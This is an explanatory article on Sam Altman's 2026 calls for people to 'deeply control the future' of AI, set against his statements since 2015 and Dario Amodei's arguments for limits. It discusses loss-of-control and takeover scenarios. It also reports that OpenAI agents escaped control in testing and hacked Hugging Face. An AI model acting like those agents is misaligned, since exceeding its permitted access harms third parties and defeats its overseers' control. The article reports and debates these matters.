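# Sam Altman's August 2026 call for people to "deeply control the future" of AI

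## What Altman said in the Senra interview

On 23 August 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcaster David Senra that with artificial intelligence "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". He was worried that a few companies, AI models or individuals might run the technology and nobody else would have a say in how it changes society. News outlets reported the remark within a day, mostly as a criticism of a rival.

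Senra hosts a weekly interview show, which began in 2025 with Spotify's Daniel Ek as its first guest, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Altman's episode, titled "Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible", lasts more than an hour. Much of it is about business: how OpenAI began, how Altman chooses researchers, how to pay for computing power, and why companies are slow to change how they work. Two Chinese sites published long versions, 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) and 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026). In both, Altman discusses power and safety only after these business topics. English-language outlets published much shorter excerpts, which sometimes quote him differently.

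OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its closest rival, Anthropic, makes the Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to be OpenAI's vice president of research. He talks about the dangers of AI more than most heads of AI companies, and he has asked governments to do more to regulate it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or a partner's, on terms the developer sets. The developer keeps the parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, so it can raise the price, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI's frontier models are closed, although the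 company released two smaller open-weight models in 2025. OpenAI is therefore well placed to be one of the few companies deciding what happens with AI, which is the situation Altman complains about.

### Two dangers

Altman told Senra that he feared two things. One was loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. The other was concentration of power, in which a few companies, people or AI systems make decisions that others cannot contest or reverse. He has continued to name these two fears, for instance in the September statement that Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. He described them most clearly on another podcast that autumn, which TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* covered on 5 November. He said there that people might "intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the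 future" to systems far more capable than themselves, or that "one person or company or country" could become much too powerful.

Loss of control usually brings to mind a system that escapes its developers' control. With the word "intentionally", Altman also includes a slower kind, in which people give decisions away one at a time because the machine seems to make them better. He ruled this out in the Senra interview. The AI Corner, a newsletter whose author watched the whole recording, quotes him refusing to accept "we don't trust or like people" as a reason to "gradually hand over control to an AI model".

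The two dangers also overlap. Altman's list of those who might end up with too much power includes models as well as companies and people. If most governments and firms came to follow the advice of a single AI model, that would be concentration of power, and it would also be loss of control if nobody could overrule the model any longer.

The two fears lead to different remedies. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may want to limit the strongest systems to a few careful people, which would concentrate power. Altman thinks some people already reason this way. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…* (2026) quotes him describing people who are "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they "feel a need to protect the world" and conclude, in his words, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals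 His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying more broadly that whenever humanity has given up freedom for security, it has suffered for it in the long run.

Altman is not denying that the risk is real. According to The AI Corner, he accepts that nobody could have proved in 2015, when OpenAI started, that the project would turn out to be safe. He objects to people who treat safety as unsolvable and then use the fear to justify leaving decisions to a small group.

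The AI Corner also reports that he treated both dangers as "anti-human outcomes dressed up as caution". "Anti-human" is the newsletter's paraphrase here, but its quotations from him make the reasoning fairly plain. Both outcomes take decisions away from ordinary people, and both can start from a low opinion of them. People who would rather let a machine decide distrust humanity in general, while those who prefer a small circle of experts distrust everyone outside it.

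Altman's charge of being anti-human fits the deliberate versions of each danger but not the accidental one. If engineers lose control of a system by mistake, nobody has expressed a view about whether people deserve to be in charge or disguised anything as caution. The charge is therefore an objection to handing decisions over on purpose. It doesn't help determine how much caution is needed against accidental loss of control, which worries many of the people he was criticising.

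### "Dear peasants"

After the "deeply control" line, the most quoted part of the interview is an impression Altman did. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* gives the fullest account of what he said leading up to it. Altman said that some people in AI, in the name of safety, are in effect offering the world a cure for all disease and very cheap goods "in exchange for people giving up their autonomy and impact over the future". A few people would have enormous wealth and power, and everyone else would get "a pretty good everything". He called this "a terrible sales pitch".

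Altman then mimicked benefactors making an offer that began "Dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". The gifts were a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment. In return, the peasants were to "stop complaining" and let the benefactors "make all the decisions about the future".

The outlets quote the ending differently. In The AI Corner, the speaker promises to be "benevolent dictators", and Altman then comments, "Not good." The New World prints "better than dictators". The phrases sound alike, but "benevolent dictators" is almost certainly right. It makes more sense as mockery, and The AI Corner's transcription seems closer because it keeps the "likes" and "you knows" that The New World removed.

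Altman has nothing against the gifts, and elsewhere in the same conversation, in 凤凰网's long version, he is enthusiastic about AI that discovers new physics and cures diseases. But he thinks that people who are healthy, rich and well entertained have still lost something the gifts do not make up for if they have no influence over where things are going. Plenty of people would agree, but this is a claim about what matters in life, and in the quoted passages he supports it only by making the alternative sound ridiculous.

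Altman's targets could reply that hardly anyone in the AI industry proposes to make all the decisions about the future. Some companies do restrict releases, giving a model only to selected or vetted users because of what it could do in the wrong hands, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. But someone can support keeping a dangerous tool from the general public, as societies do with explosives, without wanting to rule anybody. Altman's caricature is accurate only if many limited decisions of this kind could lead to a general transfer of power. They may well, but he did not explain how in the passages that the press printed.

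Taken together, the mimicry and the line about handing control to an AI model show that Altman's phrase "deeply control" rejects two futures, one in which people defer to machines and one in which a few companies decide who may use the machines and for what. Reports that mention only the second make him sound like an antitrust campaigner and leave out his view that a model shouldn't take over just because people seem untrustworthy.

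### "Evolve together"

Press reports give different versions of the sentence in which Altman said what he wanted instead of these futures. SiliconANGLE quotes it as "Society and the model will evolve together." TechRadar prints that sentence too, but a few paragraphs earlier it says Altman wants to see "society and the models... co-evolve". A Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), is closer to "co-evolve". SiliconANGLE and the Chinese summary also put the line about control before the line about evolving, while TechRadar puts it after.

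The exact wording matters little, but the outlets explained it differently. SiliconANGLE took Altman to mean that social choices, rather than the wishes of particular companies, should steer AI, so the public would decide and companies would follow. TechRadar took him to mean that AI would develop alongside people's acceptance of it, so companies would build it while the public got used to it and perhaps slowed it down in places. "Evolve together" could mean either, but only SiliconANGLE's reading fits naturally with "deeply control".

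### What the press added

Altman did not name Amodei in any of the quotations these outlets printed. The outlets inferred that he meant Amodei, with varying confidence. SiliconANGLE called the comments "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to him, the Chinese summary of Business Insider's report said "very likely", and TechRadar wrote "believed to be".

The guess is reasonable, since Amodei is the industry's best-known advocate of more safeguards and had written in June that Mythos posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity. The New World theorized more specifically that a post by Amodei on X had provoked the "dear peasants" passage. Ma (2026) covered that post in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, a week before the interview came out.

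The post doesn't fit the mimicry well, though. In the text that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei wrote that promising to cure cancer had become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust. He too was criticising the sales pitch, and in that passage he did not ask anyone to give up a say in return. The timing is also uncertain, because the episode came out on 23 August but Senra may have recorded it before Amodei posted. The New World itself pointed to Altman as another candidate for the man who promises miracles, since a year earlier he had suggested that with enough computing power AI might work out how to cure cancer.

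The press's other addition, that Altman opposes government regulation of AI, matters more for what public control could mean. TechRadar wrote that he had "expanded on his view that governments should not regulate AI", but gave no supporting quotation. SiliconANGLE reported, also without quoting him, that he disagreed with Amodei about regulation because it would mean giving up liberty for safety. The Chinese summary is more careful, giving as a possible reading what the two outlets report as his stated opinion. It says that Amodei wants a bigger role for government, and that in Altman's eyes this may be a case of trading liberty for safety.

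Altman did talk about trading off "a lot of liberty for safety", but he was voicing other people's opinion and did not mention governments. Someone can refuse to give up a lot of liberty and still accept some rules. Three weeks later, Altman welcomed a federal safety framework for AI, as Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. That is hard to reconcile with a general opposition to regulation, and the interview is poor evidence of such opposition.

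TechRadar similarly credited Altman with a belief in "the need for open models" without quoting anything from the interview. SiliconANGLE mentioned open-weight models as background, because Anthropic had not signed a July letter opposing restrictions on them. Altman does not propose open weights as the way for people to take control in the quoted parts of the interview.

### A slower change than he expected

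Altman also admitted he had been wrong to think, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, that software businesses in particular would soon be in trouble. He had underestimated how long people keep buying from the same suppliers and working in the same way. He was rather glad of the delay, because it makes the change "smoother and slower". He expects "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses", and he faulted the industry for not showing people how AI could give them more autonomy.

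### How people were supposed to do the controlling

Public control, in the broad sense, is the ability of people outside AI companies to shape what those companies build and do. They might do this through their use of the products, formal input, part ownership, voting or the law. Altman's remarks in the interview are nearly all about using the products.

Altman described OpenAI as a platform. Customers would get an API, which lets their own software use OpenAI's models, and the ability "to build anything they want on top of it". OpenAI would sell AI at every level of price and performance. The boom in small businesses is also relevant, because a person who can start a company with the help of AI has more power over their own life, whatever happens to the industry.

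Altman's second mechanism is more about safety than choice. According to 虎嗅网's summary, he wants to make AI safer by releasing it to real users, reporting incidents and repeatedly correcting the system, rather than working out the social consequences in a laboratory. He regards ChatGPT's record with about a billion users as proof that this works. This approach gives the public some influence, because the developer can learn from and act on what people do with a model and what goes wrong for them. But the developer still chooses what to release, which incidents count and what to change.

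Altman also approved of society's "built-in inertia" and "skepticism of rapid change", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). People who do not trust AI can decline to adopt it, which is an unplanned check on the industry. Altman said this reluctance has slowed the industry more than he predicted.

In the passages that SiliconANGLE, TechRadar, The New World and The AI Corner quote, Altman mentioned no election, law, regulator or court. He also described no form of public ownership and no procedure for the public to decide how a model should behave. This is a little surprising, because in April he had written that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies, a line that Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* singled out for praise. In August he attacked the idea of a few people making all the decisions,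 but the powers he described for everyone else were roughly those of a customer, who can buy, build, complain and leave but cannot overrule the company.

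## What Altman has said about concentrated power since 2015

The fear Altman described to Senra, that a few people would control AI, is one he has had almost since OpenAI was founded. In September 2025, though, he said he used to worry about it much more and now expected AI to make almost everyone more powerful. Within a few months he was warning about it again.

### The founding announcement and the Charter

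OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015, in an announcement by Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues that is reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). Altman was co-chair with Elon Musk, according to Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*. The founders wanted AI to extend the will of individual people and to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among the backers, so a few rich people were funding a technology they meant to spread evenly.

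The word "safely" allows that some AI may be too dangerous to distribute, and it leaves that judgement to the distributor. Altman's own writing that year was about the technology rather than who owned it. In a 2015 blog post quoted by Platformer, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise was about OpenAI's own conduct, and the word "unduly" left OpenAI to decide how much concentration was too much.

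The Charter also says that if a careful project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This was meant to avoid a race that left no time for precautions, but it would also have removed a strong competitor and put more of the most advanced work in one place. In 2018, OpenAI was prepared to accept some concentration for the sake of safety, a trade Altman was calling disastrous by 2026.

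### "A giant power struggle"

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, a few months after OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated him, Altman said that "the road to AGI should be a giant power struggle", then clarified that this was what he expected, not what he wanted (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Fridman said that whoever builds AGI first will get a lot of power, and asked whether Altman trusted himself with it. Altman said that no one person, himself included, should have total control of OpenAI or of AGI.

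He also complained that the directors of a non-profit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves", and said he would have liked OpenAI's to answer to the whole world as far as that was practical. He had an obvious grievance against directors who had just fired him. Still, in 2024 he was describing OpenAI as a place where too much power might collect, and he wanted somebody to have authority over it.

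### Early 2025

In a February blog post, Altman (2025) argued for leaning towards "individual empowerment" as AGI came closer, because the other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance and control. He expected this to mean giving people more control over the technology than in the past, including more open-sourcing, and accepted that some safety limits would be unpopular. He also thought the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

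In June Altman said the world should first solve alignment, by which he meant guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. It should then make superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society.

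These posts also help clarify the line about society and the model evolving together, which the press read in two ways after the Senra interview. In February 2025 Altman said the reason for launching products "early and often" was to give society and the technology "time to co-evolve". Here the company releases products and society adapts and responds, which is closer to TechRadar's reading of the August line than to SiliconANGLE's.

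### The Carlson interview

The American political commentator Tucker Carlson interviewed Altman in September 2025, and The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript. Much of the conversation is about God, suicide and the moral views that OpenAI builds into ChatGPT. Carlson also raised Altman's own power, saying that if AI was going to be more powerful than people, it would give Altman "more power than any living person".

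"I used to worry about something like that much more," Altman replied. He said he had worried a lot about AI concentrating power in "one or a handful of people or companies". He now expected "a huge up leveling of people", in which everybody, or at least "everybody that embraces the technology", would become a lot more powerful. This scared him much less than "a small number of people getting a ton more power".

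His evidence was that huge numbers of people were using ChatGPT and other chatbots and, he said, were achieving more, starting businesses and coming up with new knowledge. When Carlson asked whether he therefore expected no radical concentration of power, Altman answered, "It looks like not," and added that the trajectory could shift again. He said AI could have led to such a world if it had developed the way many people in the field once imagined. He did not describe what they had imagined, but it was presumably the scenario in Fridman's question, in which the first company to build AGI gets far ahead of everyone else.

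Mass use of chatbots is evidence against that picture, since a company that sells its models to anyone with a browser is not keeping them to itself. But it is much weaker evidence about who makes the decisions. A shopkeeper can get much more done with ChatGPT while becoming dependent on OpenAI. Everyone's abilities can rise while a few companies' power rises much faster, so the future Altman found reassuring and the one that frightened him could both happen.

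Later in the same interview, Carlson kept asking who decides how ChatGPT treats moral questions. Altman said that the person to hold accountable "is me", because he or the board could overrule those decisions. He said he lost the most sleep over very small choices about the model's behaviour, since hundreds of millions of people talk to it. He also said that users had sometimes persuaded OpenAI to lift a restriction. So people outside the company could argue against a decision, but only OpenAI could change it.

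He seems to have kept worrying about this kind of influence. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen recorded on 17 October, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). A model that shifts opinions across much of the world has a good deal of power, even if nobody planned it and every user feels more capable.

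### The worry returns

At a town hall in January 2026, Altman predicted that by the end of the year a few hundred dollars' worth of computing might produce software that used to take a team a year, as Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter* reports. He then said that "you can imagine worlds in which AI really concentrates power and wealth", and that preventing this should be one of the main goals of policy. He had told Carlson that cheap and powerful AI spreads power around, but he now thought it might concentrate power unless governments acted.

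In February Altman called Anthropic "authoritarian" and its new commercials dishonest, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). The four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl, mocked advertising inside chatbot conversations. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in a cheaper version of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier.

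In the same post Altman claimed that Anthropic "wants to control what people do with AI", and he warned that "one authoritarian company" would be "a dark path". PC Gamer's *Sam Altman outs himself as massive baby* found this absurd as an answer to a joke about advertising. But Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* quotes his argument that OpenAI is committed to free access because "access creates agency", and his claim that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States. If free access gives people power, advertisements that pay for it help to spread power. But the argument also presents a decision about revenue as a matter of freedom. The rivalry was already bitter. Fortune (2026) recalls that in May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco describing itself as "the one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to Altman's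 firing.

Two weeks later, at an international AI summit in Delhi, he said, without naming a competitor, that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026). At a briefing the same day, he said it would be "disastrously bad" for a single firm or nation to hold all the power over AI, even for the sake of safety, according to Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power*. He said OpenAI preferred to put the tools in people's hands and let society wrestle with the consequences, though it might start conservatively.

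The audience was receptive. India was OpenAI's fastest-growing market, with 100 million weekly ChatGPT users according to NDTV, and its government had good reason to welcome a warning against one country owning the technology, since India had no leading AI company of its own. But Altman went beyond promoting OpenAI's business. In the same speech, he said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*.

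The Delhi speech also contains an early version of the "dear peasants" passage. NewsDrum's *Democratisation of AI only fair and safe path forward* (2026) reports Altman as saying that some people want "effective totalitarianism" in exchange for a cure for cancer, and that he did not think anyone should accept the trade. He said this six months before Amodei's August post about cancer cures, which seems to weaken The New World's theory that the post provoked the mimicry, although Altman may have had Amodei in mind both times.

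### The ring of power

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Nobody was hurt. Altman responded with a personal blog post that compared the struggle over AGI to the "ring of power" in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. His solution, as quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, was to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring". He proposed to do this by empowering individuals and making sure that the democratic system stays in control. He also wrote in the post that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies.

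The comparison is odd, because in Tolkien's story the ring corrupts its owner and the heroes destroy it rather than share it. PC Gamer's *It has a real ring of power dynamic to it* (2026) made fun of this, and also raised a more serious objection to Altman's statement that OpenAI wants to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". It asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to democratise the technology. That objection is too strong as it stands, because any company that builds AI will have some say in it. But not having "all the power" is a very loose limit, since a company could hold most of the power and still meet it.

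Two weeks later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) addressed concentrated power in the first of five principles for OpenAI. He wrote that either "a small handful of companies" would hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people would hold it in a decentralised way. He said OpenAI would resist the first outcome. It would give everyone access and work to ensure that key decisions about AI come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI labs.

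The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman contrasted power held by a few companies with power held by the people, but did not offer competing providers as an alternative. If decentralisation means everybody has access to AGI, one company could provide all of it and still call the result decentralised.

Altman also conceded in the document that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand the new risks that AI brings. In the same passage, he promised that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. He has since talked less about this trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in July that humanity has suffered every time it gave up freedom for security.

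In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, repeated the commitment in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* and added governments and individuals to those who should not hold too much power. *Built for broad benefit* says that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". In 2015 the founders had wanted to distribute AI only as widely as was safe, and in June 2025 Altman had wanted to solve alignment before spreading superintelligence. By 2026 he was presenting wide distribution as a way to make AI safer, which makes it much harder to justify holding anything back.

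His language was stronger still on the Relentless podcast, released on 26 July. In an edited Chinese translation, *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), Altman describes the central struggle of the period as one between AI authoritarianism and freedom. He says one of his biggest worries is a small number of people or companies who think they need to control the world. His defence against authoritarianism is to make AI extremely abundant, cheap and powerful and give it to everyone, which OpenAI already wanted to do. He lists chips, energy, data centres and robots as the obstacles.

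OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which studies how to protect individual rights as AI advances, also ranked the danger this high. It wrote in *Introducing AI Futures* that concentration of power is, in the long run, the largest and most serious category of risk.

### After the Senra interview

Shortly before these autumn statements, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of control during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Altman's August remarks had hardly touched on this kind of accidental loss of control. At a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina at the start of September, he said that progress in safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (3 September).

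On stage at the same meeting he said "people should run the future, not AI". He also said of OpenAI, "We do not want to be the only company," and added that capturing all the value would be bad for global stability. This partly answers The Decoder's complaint from April, because he now said it was good for other companies to exist. He didn't say how many there should be, or what OpenAI would do if it were winning.

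In mid-September he wrote the post on X about the two ways AI could go very badly. Scribner quotes him describing a "narrow middle path" between them, on which neither AI itself nor a small group of people gains too much control. The post is more even-handed than the Senra interview, where he mostly ridiculed people who are too frightened of the machines. He was also more specific about what the powerful might do, writing that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else".

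He returned to this on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. He said some AI companies could gain "undue influence on the economy" and "push a worldview out on people", and that "the world is right to be afraid of this". Constantin (2026), in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, reports that Altman also called the Hugging Face breach the worst accident OpenAI had seen. His quoted remarks about influence made no exception for OpenAI, and it would be difficult to make one, because a year earlier he had told Carlson that he could overrule decisions about how ChatGPT answers moral questions.

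Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that a small number of companies or countries should not hold the power of advanced AI. He also said that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). He had called Amodei's company authoritarian in February, but around the time of his UN remarks he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

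*Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) is a conversation between Altman and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published on 29 October. A single superintelligence could bring about both of the dangers he describes at once. Altman also told Collison that the AI industry had explained itself badly. He said ordinary people hear that AI may cure cancer and make things cheaper, and that they will have no job and no "control, or choice, or freedom" over their future. He was describing the "dear peasants" bargain again, this time from the peasants' side and as a criticism of his own industry.

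In early November he wrote on X that people "should always be in control of the future" and should not cede it to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Accepting a limit on progress goes further than anything in the quoted parts of the Senra interview. But "people" can mean everybody or just a few. The requirement would be met even if twelve executives firmly controlled a superintelligence, so it addresses loss of control to AI but not concentrated power.

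### Did events change his mind?

Altman has favoured spreading AI widely since OpenAI was founded, and even to Carlson he described a few people gaining a lot more power as the worse outcome. His estimate of how likely that outcome is has changed. He was very worried at some point before September 2025, fairly relaxed that month, and worried again by January. He told Carlson why he had relaxed, but in the 2026 statements, as published or reported, he does not mention having been relaxed or say what made him worry again. The April promise to explain changes covered OpenAI's operating principles, not Altman's forecasts, but an explanation would have been in the same spirit.

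Altman may have changed his message because he learned something new. He had warned Carlson that the trajectory might shift, and at Dreamforce he said that the models had come further and faster than people expected. Anthropic's restricted Mythos model may well explain why he spoke in July of small groups who think they need to control the world. But it can't explain what he said in January and February, because Anthropic didn't announce it until April, and the Hugging Face breach came even later. General progress in AI over the autumn of 2025 might explain those earlier remarks, and his January comments about the collapsing cost of software suggest this, but he never drew the connection himself.

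The other possibility is that his emphasis follows OpenAI's competitive position. He was relaxed about concentrated power when the discussion was about him, and became alarmed in February, during a quarrel with Anthropic about advertising. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story rested on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI", Platformer reported. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a caricature. By then Anthropic had become a serious threat to OpenAI. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $800 billion, level with OpenAI's, and its latest reported revenue was running at $30 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's $25 billion.

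Competition explains fairly well whom Altman has warned about. In the Charter and the Fridman interview, the potential holder of too much power was OpenAI or Altman himself. In early 2025 it was authoritarian governments, and in February 2026 it was Anthropic. Competition explains the worry itself less well, because OpenAI had put it in writing in 2018, before Anthropic existed. It also doesn't explain the January town hall, where he asked for policy and attacked nobody, or his statements in September, when he sided with Amodei on slowing down and told the public it was right to fear companies like his own.

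The reversal is also easy to exaggerate. Three months before the Carlson interview, Altman was still writing that superintelligence should not be too concentrated, and four months after it he was worried again. In the interview, he was responding to Carlson's suggestion, on camera, that he was about to become the most powerful person alive. Almost any chief executive would have tried to sound reassuring, and that may explain much of the difference without a change of mind or a commercial plan.

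## The argument that fear of AI leads to control by a few

Altman told Senra that fear of losing control of AI could itself bring about the other danger he described, by persuading people to leave the technology to a small group. He has never set this argument out in full, but his remarks between July and October 2026 supply four steps:

1. The risks of AI frighten people.
2. Frightened people accept limits on who may use the strongest models.
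3. These limits leave the big decisions with a few companies.
4. That power is hard to take back.

If all four hold, a policy meant to prevent one disaster helps cause another. Whether that happens depends largely on what kind of limit frightened people ask for.

### From fear to limits

AI frightens many people, and Altman has added to the fear. At the G20 meeting in September, he told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody". According to *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei warned ten days later that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a warning* (2026), he called the pace a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

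In the Senra interview, Altman treated this fear as clouding people's judgement. Amodei thinks it is well founded. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he rejected the industry's habit of saying that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because "they correctly perceive that its risks are real", and called their concern "democratic accountability working as it should". If he is right, limits that the public asks for are one way people control the future, even when Altman dislikes them.

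A week before the Senra interview came out, Amodei also conceded in his post on X about cancer, quoted in The New World, that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises. His remedy, "actually curing cancer", would probably win back a good deal of trust. It wouldn't answer Altman's objection, though, because people can trust a company completely and still have no way to overrule it, and gratitude might even lead them to question it less.

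Fear of AI leads to limits on users less reliably than Altman suggests, because frightened people can also ask for limits on companies. In late September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party, Sunil (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*. Such a measure takes decisions away from an AI company without restricting its current customers.

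The slowdown Amodei called for would also mainly limit developers. His call was a change from January, when he thought a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, reported that Altman backed the call the same day and promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. Altman argues that fear of AI leads to control by a few, but here it led both men to accept more restraint on their own companies. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down could still protect their lead, but only if nobody else used the time to catch up.

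### Amodei's case for limits

*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026, makes the fullest argument for restricting what people can do with AI. Altman often talks about empowering individuals, but Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 warning of "a surprising and terrible empowerment" of extreme individuals.

He starts from the fact that mass killing takes motive and ability, and few people have had both. Someone who can make and release a plague is probably a trained molecular biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. A capable enough model could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months, as technical support does with a computer problem. The loner would then have the biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons for restraint.

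Amodei offers some evidence that this is close. Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 flu. The measurements come from a company with a position to defend, and a tripled chance may still be tiny if the original chance was. But Amodei's argument doesn't depend on a high probability, because a successful attack could kill millions.

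Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could carry out a biological attack may not want to. Biological weapons are slow, likely to infect the attacker, and hard to aim at particular people. Amodei accepts that this offers some protection, and says he would bet against an attack happening immediately after one became widely possible. But he won't rely on it over several years and millions of people, because even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". Defence is also slower than attack in biology, since a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise detection and vaccination.

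The limits Amodei proposed in January are narrower than Altman's imitation suggests. Anthropic trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons and runs a classifier, a second system that detects and blocks dangerous answers. The classifiers add close to 5% to the cost of running some models. Anybody can still rent the model, with the same restriction for everyone. Amodei wants the law to support such safeguards because a competitor could save money by dropping them.

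He is also wary of governments doing too much. In the essay he asks for rules that are "as simple as possible" and warns that a badly designed law could waste everyone's time on tests that don't improve safety. He says transparency laws are the right start and stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence. By June he thought that evidence existed. He wanted governments to be able to block a frontier model that failed safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and warned that the most powerful systems might soon need to be treated more like nuclear materials.

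### The Mythos restrictions

Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits Altman's argument much better than its filters do, because the company limited who could use the model. According to *Dario Altman*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei announced in April 2026 that Mythos was too dangerous to sell, and Anthropic gave it to vetted parties instead.

Anthropic's reason was cybersecurity. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that frontier models such as Mythos could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. A model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them, so a filter can't easily separate good requests from bad ones. Giving defenders the model first lets them repair flaws before attackers have the same help. In January Amodei had written that cyber defence had at least some hope of keeping up with attack, which makes a head start more useful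 in cybersecurity than in biology.

Amodei had also written in January that cyberattacks were much less likely than biological ones to kill people. So Anthropic's tightest restriction on access was for the danger he considered less deadly. That makes some sense if the restriction is temporary and filters don't work well. But it might also start a habit of restricting access, since the next model could be more dangerous and the case for withholding it stronger.

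Altman can fairly say that with Mythos a company decided, on its own judgement, which organisations were safe enough to have a strategically important tool. But the decision did not come about in the way he describes, because Anthropic acted on its own fear. It didn't have to frighten the public into accepting the decision, since it owned the model and could sell or withhold it as it liked.

OpenAI has the same freedom and has apparently used it. Mother Jones (2026) reported in April, citing Axios, that OpenAI was finishing a model it would release only to a select group of companies. If restricting release is a step towards rule by a few, both companies have moved in that direction. Altman could still object to restrictions that last too long or cover too much, but he would need a way to tell acceptable restrictions from dangerous ones.

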